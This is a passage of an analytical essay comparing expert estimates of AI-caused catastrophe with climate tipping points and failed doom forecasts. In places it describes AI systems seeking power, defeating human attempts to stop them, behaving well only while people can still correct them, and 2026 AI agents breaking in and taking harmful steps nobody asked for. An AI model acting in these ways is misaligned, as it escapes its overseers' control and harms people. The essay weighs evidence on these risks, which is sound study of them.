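Readers also have to check what a survey means by "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and humanity has been through many events of that size.

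### Experts, superforecasters and why they disagree

To improve on one-off questionnaires, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes for good explanations. The institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing it by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the lesser disaster of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups.

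It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines and plenty of precedents, such as elections. The experts know more about AI, but some of them probably entered the field because they already feared AI. When the institute checked the tournament's early questions in 2025, both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. That should reduce confidence in the superforecasters on this subject, but it doesn't confirm the experts' 3% estimate, because rapid progress is only one of several things an extinction would require.

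Estimates of the probability of AI doom range from Yann LeCun's practically zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. To find out why experts disagree, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other saw it as something closer to a new species, likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried people also knew the least about AI safety theory. Much of MIRI's argument depends on instrumental convergence, but 63% of the whole sample had either never heard of the concept or knew only its name.

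Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to look them up. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through one fellowship programme, so they had probably read many of the same things. They were, in turn, less familiar than the other respondents with some standard ideas in machine learning.

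Published estimates can also influence later ones. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with far less spread than among human researchers. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the training data probably contained the published polls. A human researcher who has read for years that the usual answer is 5 or 10% has the same problem to a lesser degree.

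### The numbers after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the public heard estimates from people building the systems. Coxon gave no percentage when he left Anthropic, but he did give a date in his post, "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who backed him, put the chance at more than 10% within the next ten years and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes Samuel Marks, head of another Anthropic safety team, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

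Several colleagues backed Coxon without giving a number. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". In Zeteo's collection of posts, Anna Wang of Anthropic described his fear as common among her peers, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what probability he would put on literal extinction. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was reasonable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability at about 50%, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

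Coverage of these estimates soon dropped their dates and conditions. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" a greater than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The estimate came from one researcher, Hubinger, and covers the ten years to 2036. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% that researchers gave for a loss of control in a 2022 AI Impacts survey, but that question had no such deadline. The deadline matters because a 10% risk in every decade would leave about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of getting through a century.

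Company staff see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders don't, so their alarm is some evidence that those results are worrying. They also seem sincere. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, for example, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. But staff at one company read the same arguments and talk to each other, so ten people who agree on 10% are weaker evidence than ten independent estimates. Reaching a large audience doesn't make their statements more likely to be true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people encounter it, whether or not it is true.

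### Ord's comparison and Carlsmith's six steps

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put it at about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and about 1 in 10 for AI that humans fail to align. He assumed a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century, so his estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it does. He found no convincing mechanism by which climate change, even at extreme levels of warming, could permanently end humanity's prospects. He gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance mostly to allow for what researchers may have overlooked.

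Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he overrated AI and underrated climate change by that much, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. However, he was comparing permanent catastrophes. A collapse that killed billions would not count if people recovered after two centuries, so his 1 in 1,000 is no reason to dismiss the kind of collapse that Bendell expected. In 2024 Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen, because the highest emission paths had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity.

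Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the route to AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
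| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that are unsafe but attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the third and fifth probabilities to 80% raises it to about 21%, and halving them to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. Nobody has data that would rule out either choice. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report arrived at totals from below one in a million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to over 10% in 2022.

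Critics such as Yudkowsky object that people are reluctant to give any single step a probability as high as 98%, so the combined probability shrinks as an analyst adds steps. The six steps also describe only one route to disaster and leave out others, such as a human dictator using AI to take permanent control. But the breakdown has a big advantage over a bare p(doom) because two people can find out which step they disagree about. Thorstad and Soares, for example, can focus their argument on the third step.

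By this point "the chance of AI doom" has meant quite different things:

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, published in 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
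| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A century from 2020 | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years from 2026 | Over 10% |

### Should governments use such numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no available method gives a reliable probability of an AI takeover. Past cases can't supply one because nothing similar enough has happened. Nor can it be calculated, because nobody has a theory of takeovers comparable to the astronomers' theory of orbits. That leaves personal judgement, but no one can show that a forecaster is good at judging rare catastrophes, since telling a true 1% from a true 0.01% would take a very long record. They add that a government must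 justify restrictions on people's freedom in terms those people could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this standard. They prefer measures that make sense whatever the probability is, such as stronger defences against misuse.

Some researchers won't give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

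But a government that declines to estimate the danger still has to decide what to do. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) points out that a government that leaves AI alone acts as if the danger were small. Price compares this to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a failure risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Neither group had thousands of launches to count, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously.

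The reply shows that policymakers can't avoid probabilities, but not which probability they should use. As Price accepts, Challenger's engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence. How much the choice of probability matters depends on the policy's drawbacks. Suppose a rule on testing AI systems would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the starting risk is 0.38%, the rule would save about three million lives on average; if it is 10%, the rule would save 80 million. A rule with few drawbacks is worth having at either figure. A worldwide halt that delayed new medicines for decades might be worth it at 10% but not at 0.38%, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a strong one for a decision like that.

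### How the evidence differs

In climate science, measurements can slowly settle arguments between experts. In 1979, American scientists put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. By 2021, the IPCC had used decades more observations and better records of past climates to narrow the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. No body of data has similarly narrowed the range of p(doom) estimates.

AI researchers do have experiments, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are direct evidence that present models sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for. This is relevant to the fourth of Carlsmith's steps, though the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth, whether a far more capable system could defeat every human attempt to stop it. To estimate that, researchers have to extrapolate from systems they can study to one that doesn't exist.

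The evidence for climate collapse extends further along the chain of events than the evidence for AI extinction, but it runs out somewhere between crop failures and the collapse of states. Beyond that point, both groups of forecasters depend on judgement, though the climate forecasters know roughly how hot the world will be for a given path of emissions.

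## Tipping points and points of no return

How bad a climate collapse or an AI takeover could get depends partly on whether it would stop by itself once it began. People who doubt that it would stop by itself often speak of a "point of no return", but they use the phrase to mean four different things.

| What people mean | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: a level past which a system behaves differently | A sea wall keeps a town dry until the tide rises above it | An AI system becomes able to get past its developer's security |
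| Self-sustaining feedback: a change that causes enough further change to keep itself going | A melting ice sheet sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster | AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still |
| Irreversible change: one that remains after its cause has gone | A species dies out | A developer publishes a model and cannot recall the copies |
| Last date for effective action: the latest moment at which a given measure would still work | The year by which emissions have to start falling if warming is to stay under a chosen limit | The last month in which auditors could enter AI companies before machines do most of the research |

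A threshold, an irreversible change and a last date for action can each occur without the others. Water floods over a sea wall once it rises past a certain height, but the flooding stops when the tide goes out. An extinct species never returns, but its loss need not cause other extinctions. A last date applies only to a particular measure. When Nate Soares said that time had run out, he meant for technical safeguards, not for a political halt. The "12 years" that climate activists counted down from 2018 was also a last date for action, not a threshold in the atmosphere.

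### How strong a feedback has to be

Jem Bendell's case for "runaway" climate change relied on feedbacks, but most feedbacks don't run away. Suppose something warms the planet by one degree, and each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree, for example because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. The first degree causes f of a degree, which in turn causes f × f, and so on:

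1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

If each round of feedback is f times the size of the one before, the total is twice the initial change when f is 0.5 and ten times when f is 0.9. At 1 or above, the rounds never shrink, so the sum has no limit. Below 1, even a strong feedback levels off once the initial change stops growing.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself cause about 1.2°C of warming. The IPCC's best estimate of 3°C includes feedbacks, so the planet's feedback factor, f, is about 0.6. As f gets closer to 1, small increases in f add much more warming. The same doubling would cause 4°C of warming if f were 0.7 and 6°C if it were 0.8. This sensitivity helps explain why scientists took so long to narrow their estimates.

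No physical process grows forever, so a feedback with f above 1 continues until something brings f below 1. A forest fire spreads while each burning tree ignites more than one other tree, and dies down when it reaches a river or runs out of trees.

A change can also be irreversible without running away. The top of the Greenland ice sheet is over three kilometres high, where the air is very cold. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air. If the whole sheet disappeared and the temperature then returned to its old level, new snow would fall on low, warm ground and melt every summer, so the ice would not regrow. Julius Garbe and colleagues simulated this for Antarctica in *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020). The western part of the sheet did not regain its present size until the world was at least 1°C colder than before industrialisation. Such a loss is permanent for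 practical purposes, but it is also limited, since melting all of Greenland's ice would raise the sea by about seven metres and no further.

### Which parts of the climate could tip

Tim Lenton and colleagues formalised the idea in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008). They looked for parts of the climate, at least about 1,000 kilometres across, that a small extra push could move into a different state. They focused on those that human decisions could tip within about a century, with consequences appearing within about a thousand years. They considered Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet the most threatened. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues point out that Lenton and colleagues acknowledged how few tipping points had been convincingly established. They add that most scientists no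 longer count Arctic summer sea ice as one, because it shrinks in proportion to warming and seems able to recover.

In 2018 Will Steffen, the climate scientist who thought Bendell might be ahead of the game, led a more alarming paper, *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, usually known as the "Hothouse Earth" paper. "Hothouse Earth" suggested that tipping elements could trigger one another, and that a threshold for the whole planet might lie at around 2°C. Beyond it, the Earth would go on warming for centuries even if people cut their emissions. The paper presented this as a risk to investigate rather than a forecast, and included no new simulations. It estimated that if people warmed the world by 2°C, weaker carbon sinks, thawing permafrost and dying forests would add only about 0.47°C by 2100. In the formula above, that corresponds to an f of about 0.2, far from a runaway,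 though slower feedbacks would add more warming in later centuries.

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, estimated where the threshold for each element lies and how long the change would take. These are some of their results:

| Tipping element | Best estimate of threshold (range) | Time the change would take |
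|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | About 10 years |
| Sinking of cold water in the Labrador Sea | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | About 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat north | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | About 50 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | About 100 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | About 2,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | About 10,000 years |

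The ranges matter more than the best estimates. Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022), a press release on the study, says the world was already at risk of passing five tipping points. This means that the warming so far, about 1.1°C, fell within the estimated ranges for five thresholds, not that anyone had seen five systems tip.

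The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which Lenton led, went further and concluded that warm-water reefs were already crossing their threshold. It put that threshold at about 1.2°C of warming, and the world had already warmed by about 1.4°C. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, objected that some corals are adapting and that some reefs might survive even 2°C. So experts can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even in an ecosystem that divers can inspect.

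How long a process takes affects what crossing its threshold commits people to. In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (2023), Nils Bochow and colleagues simulated Greenland's future and found a threshold for abrupt ice loss between 1.7 and 2.3°C of warming. But even after far greater warming, people could still prevent much of the melting if the temperature fell back below 1.5°C within a few centuries. People may therefore have centuries to act after an ice sheet crosses its threshold, but they have much less time with coral reefs. Kopp and colleagues note that people can also adapt far better to several metres of sea-level rise over many centuries than over one or two.

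### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, though they don't agree on what the term covers. A note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists meanings that range from AI helping with AI research in any way to growth that keeps speeding up.

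*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why "unquestionably" was too strong. More capable AI helps to find better algorithms, which make AI more capable. The paper measures each link in this loop with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. It multiplies the elasticities around the loop and adds the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below 1 because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any extra researchers or computers. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 its growth rate falls.

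The threshold of 1 has a different meaning here than in the climate formula. When f is below 1, the warming from a given push adds up to a fixed total. An AI loop below 1 can still produce increasingly capable systems, though at a declining percentage rate, and the last of them could still be dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues multiplied three factors to see which side of the line AI is on. They put the first, the return to research, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They put the second, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, at 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. For the product to exceed 1, the third factor, the effect of capability on research effort, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the difference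 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real effect is about 9% per point. They base this on Anthropic, whose models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Opus 4.8 and whose engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. They think the reported fourfold increase is very probably exaggerated, so they conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

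The gap between the 9% estimate and the threshold is smaller than it looks, because the 9% is an average over the whole period and the economists think the effect is growing. They also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and if research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

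A loop that passes 1 may later fall back below it. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation, each accounting for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that one free, the total cost would only halve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at anything else. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, predicts that such obstacles will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. The METR note, by two members of Cunningham's team, finds none of the evidence for these obstacles overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

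*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research and development. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. Since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to a Chinese news report, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper estimates the return to research at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If that held after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

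This is compatible with Cunningham's result, because his team measured a loop in which people still do much of the work. But the two papers use different values for the return to research, and Cunningham's value of 1 leaves much less room for acceleration. Anthropic says its systems complete 26% of its AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That shows how quickly automation can spread, but the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

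They advise governments to act before an intelligence explosion begins, by putting auditors inside AI companies, possibly limiting how fast capabilities grow, and preparing emergency plans. Axios reported the warning under the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026).

People might not notice when AI self-improvement passes a tipping point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. The ratio of the two works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of people each patient infects. When it first rises above 1, the extra growth may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. Progress can also be rapid while the ratio is below 1, for instance because companies have bought more computers. Because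 companies learn from one another, the ratio can exceed 1 for the whole industry while it is below 1 at every company.

In Burtsev's model, the ratio can also fall back below 1 as discoveries become harder. An intelligence explosion could therefore end on its own, so its start is not necessarily a point of no return. The irreversible part would be whatever the AI systems had done, or become able to do, by then. The model is mathematical, its scenarios are only illustrative, and it doesn't estimate the current ratio.

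### The first critical try

MIRI's warning that a failure might leave nobody to try again doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the first run of a system able to kill everyone the "first critical try", on which alignment has to succeed. On this view, once AI crosses the threshold of being able to defeat humanity, an alignment failure could be irreversible, even if reaching that threshold took decades of ordinary research. A rapid feedback loop would make things worse by leaving researchers less time to study weaker systems first. An intelligence explosion need not be a catastrophe, though, if the systems it produced were aligned.

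Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he argues that people can still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Similarly, the first crew to land on the Moon had only one chance, but an earlier crew had rehearsed everything except the landing. The comparison is imperfect because a spacecraft behaves the same way whether or not the flight is a rehearsal, while a sufficiently capable AI system might behave well only as long as people could still correct it. How much researchers can learn from earlier experiments therefore depends on whether they can detect that a system would do this.

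### The dispute over "tipping points"

Social scientists first used "tipping" to describe how white residents left American neighbourhoods once the non-white population passed a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* popularised the term in 2000, and climate scientists soon adopted it, partly to convey urgency. Kopp and colleagues now want researchers to stop using it as a common label for so many different things.

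Critics of the term "tipping point" object that it combines abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification, which often occur separately. Ice sheet loss, for example, is irreversible and self-amplifying but slow. The Atlantic circulation may not have a threshold at all, since in at least some climate models it collapses in some runs and survives in others with the same emissions.

The term also encourages people to mistake political targets for physical limits. Governments chose 1.5°C as a benchmark for limiting harm, and scientists have found no sudden jump in harm at that temperature, but research in 2017 found that participants in the international climate talks commonly confused the two. People who think 1.5°C is a physical limit may give up when the world passes it, or demand risky measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, to stay just below it. If the world passes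 1.5°C and no sudden disaster follows, people may trust the next warning less. According to Grist, Kopp thinks the emphasis on tipping points may have made sense 20 years ago, when the effects of climate change were less obvious.

Part of this criticism does not apply to those who use the term more carefully. Armstrong McKay and colleagues require a change to be self-perpetuating but not fast, so ice sheets fit their definition. They also give wide ranges, and the Earth Commission's press release says that the risks increase with each tenth of a degree, which is close to the message Kopp and colleagues prefer. *Tipping into Confusion*, a blog post about the dispute, describes the phrase as shorthand for complex systems whose feedbacks change. That is a reasonable defence of its use among specialists, but the phrase is less helpful to readers who don't know what it stands for.

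There is also little evidence that talk of tipping points makes people fatalistic. Kopp and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points felt no more or less able to control climate change than people who read about gradual warming. This result fits poorly with both the critics' claim that the phrase paralyses people and the hopes of scientists who adopted it to spur people to act.

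Some of the criticism applies to AI too. "Recursive self-improvement" has as many meanings as "tipping point". If a government capped the share of AI research that machines may do, the cap would be a benchmark like 1.5°C. A company could exceed it and still control its systems, or stay below it and still be unsafe. If leading researchers announced that an intelligence explosion had begun and progress then levelled off, fewer people would believe them the next time.

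Kopp and colleagues also ask what a government would do if, and only if, it knew that a system was about to cross a threshold. For most climate tipping points, they find little beyond faster emission cuts and emergency attempts to cool the planet or preserve its ice. With AI, a government could stop a training run, halt automated research or disconnect the computers, and these measures could take effect within hours. Knowing the threshold would therefore be more useful for AI than for most of the climate. To locate it, outsiders would need figures that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

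## Dated predictions and what followed them

A claim with a date is easier to check than one without, but the date can mean several things. It may be when a catastrophe will happen, when a step towards it will happen, or when people have to act to prevent it. It may also be part of a scenario describing one way events could go.

| Kind of claim | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the catastrophe | Guy McPherson: no humans on Earth by 2026 | Marcus Williams of OpenAI: a 70% chance of doom within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
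| Forecast of an intermediate event | Peter Wadhams: no summer ice in the Arctic by 2016 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher: AI that can replace a company's programmers by mid-2028 |
| Deadline for action | "We have 12 years" | Auditors must enter AI companies before machines do most of the research |
| Scenario | Emissions stay level until mid-century and then fall | *AI 2027* |

News reports and opponents tend to treat all of these as forecasts of the catastrophe. When a summer ends with ice still on the Arctic Ocean, or a deadline passes, people conclude that a prediction of the end of the world has failed.

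### McPherson's extinction dates

In late 2016 McPherson said on New Zealand television that he couldn't imagine "there will be a human on the planet in 10 years". Daily Caller News Foundation's *Biologist Says Humanity Won’t Survive To See Thanksgiving 2026* restated this as a specific date. In March 2018 he kept to the timetable but suggested that extinction might come sooner, according to Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018). By that October he was predicting no humans "by 2026". He has also given a later date, writing in Weekly Hubris' *Only Love Remains* that he had realised more than 15 years earlier that people had triggered events likely to cause extinction by 2030.

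About eight billion people were alive when 2026 began, and the ten years from his television remark run out late that year. The warming he based his prediction on has not happened either. He had expected the temperature within that decade to come close to the highest of the last two billion years. Earth has been more than 10°C warmer than it is now, but by 2025 people had warmed it by about 1.4°C. The lack of such extreme warming counts against his theory much more than if the planet had heated up as he expected and people had survived.

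*Humanity Has Only A Few More Months To Live*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Issues & Insights, calls McPherson a crank but presents his prediction as the latest in a series of "forecasts of doom" that includes those by Al Gore, King Charles and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The failure of McPherson's prediction is no evidence about their claims, which anyone can check separately.

### Peter Wadhams and the Arctic ice

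Wadhams, the polar scientist on whom Jem Bendell relied, forecast an intermediate event, the loss of the Arctic's summer sea ice. Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice free might be missing the point* quotes an email in which he said he had long predicted that the summer ice would collapse in 2015–16. Atlas Obscura's *Climate Scientist Claims the Arctic Could Be Ice-Free This Summer* reports that he gave a conference a new date, 2020, in 2014. Two years later he brought the date forward to 2017 or 2018. World Economic Forum's *'Ships will sail over the North Pole by 2017'* (2016) explains that he meant ships would be able to cross the pole, but about a million square kilometres of ice would survive in channels and along coasts. Scientists commonly use that amount as the limit for calling the Arctic "ice-free", though many readers would picture an empty ocean.

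Wadhams's prediction missed by a wide margin. Bastasch, in *The Arctic Was Supposed To Be Ice-Free In 2016*, cites the National Snow and Ice Data Center's figure of 1.6 million square miles (about 4.1 million square kilometres) of ice in September 2016. The later dates also passed without an ice-free summer. Wadhams was right, though, that the ice was in serious decline. The 2016 minimum tied for the second-lowest on record, and the Met Office's *Arctic sea ice melt season 2016* notes that the ice shrank that far despite a fairly cool summer.

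Wadhams's main mistake was to be so precise. He trusted measurements over climate models, which had indeed underestimated the melting. But on his blog Climate Lab Book (2016), the climate scientist Ed Hawkins cited research showing that, because of natural variability alone, the first ice-free summer could fall anywhere in a span of about 20 years, so even a perfect model could not have picked the year. Hawkins also compared Wadhams's expectations for 2016 with forecasts from 40 international groups, none of which expected a record low. In Climate Home News (2016), he encouraged scientists to publish predictions in advance, because this tests their understanding, but asked them to document their methods.

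The press made some forecasts sound more official than they were. Newspapers reported that a US Navy model predicted an ice-free Arctic summer by 2016. According to Carbon Brief's *Could Arctic summers be sea ice free in three years time*, the modeller replied that the date had not come from that model and his projection was "not 'the US Navy prediction'". Scientists who reviewed Wadhams's 2016 claim for Science Feedback's *Arctic will be ice free in summer next year* expected an ice-free summer in about 30 to 40 years. They worried that people would blame science as a whole when Wadhams's date passed.

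Mainstream projections of global temperature have done far better. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, whose review Bendell's critics cited against him, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the reviewers adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual greenhouse gas emissions. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, ran about 50% too warm, largely because he expected people to emit more methane and other industrial gases than they did, and less because of flaws in his model of the atmosphere.

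### How 12 to 34 years became 12

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at its current rate. Headline writers took the lower figure and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, scientists converted the limit into a carbon budget, and others calculated how long the budget would last at present emissions. Each conversion made the goal easier to grasp, but the final number looked like a date on which disaster would begin.

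The number had another basis in the same IPCC report, which found that paths keeping warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, required carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. So "12 years" was a reasonable summary of how long governments had to make a very large cut, but not of how long civilization had left.

Asayama and colleagues object to deadlines for several reasons. Politicians who are about to miss one may extend it instead of cutting emissions, for instance by letting the temperature exceed the limit temporarily. They could also reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would keep the temperature down while carbon dioxide kept accumulating, but someone would have to remove the carbon later. An emergency with a deadline can also become an excuse for authoritarian government. And if the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may stop listening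 to climate scientists. Asayama and colleagues therefore urge the IPCC to reject the 12-year claim in public.

In *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, Dierickx (2019) finds these objections to deadlines conservative and points out that climate negotiations and protest movements already organise around a temperature target. This is a fair reply, since a target implies a latest date for meeting it. Asayama and colleagues offer no experiment showing that deadlines cause the harms they describe. Their strongest point is that a deadline creates an imaginary cliff edge, whereas most climate damage increases gradually.

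"Three years to safeguard our climate", a 2017 *Nature* essay by seven prominent figures in climate policy, set an earlier deadline. It warned that if emissions merely stayed level after 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable", as quoted in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020). Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then rose to new records. The warning looks about right for 1.5°C, because the world has already warmed by nearly that much and emissions aren't falling quickly. It was too strong for 2°C, which governments could still avoid exceeding. Such claims are hard to score, partly because a missed deadline for action may mean that people ignored a correct warning.

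### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Eliezer Yudkowsky now fears superintelligence, but he once looked forward to it. Around 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He expected this to begin the Singularity, a period in which minds greater than ours would transform the world. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That disavowal is honest, but the early dates are still evidence against his ability to predict the timing of AI progress. They don't refute his present argument, which gives no date for superintelligence.

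The best-known dated account of AI doom is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, people slow AI development and survive.

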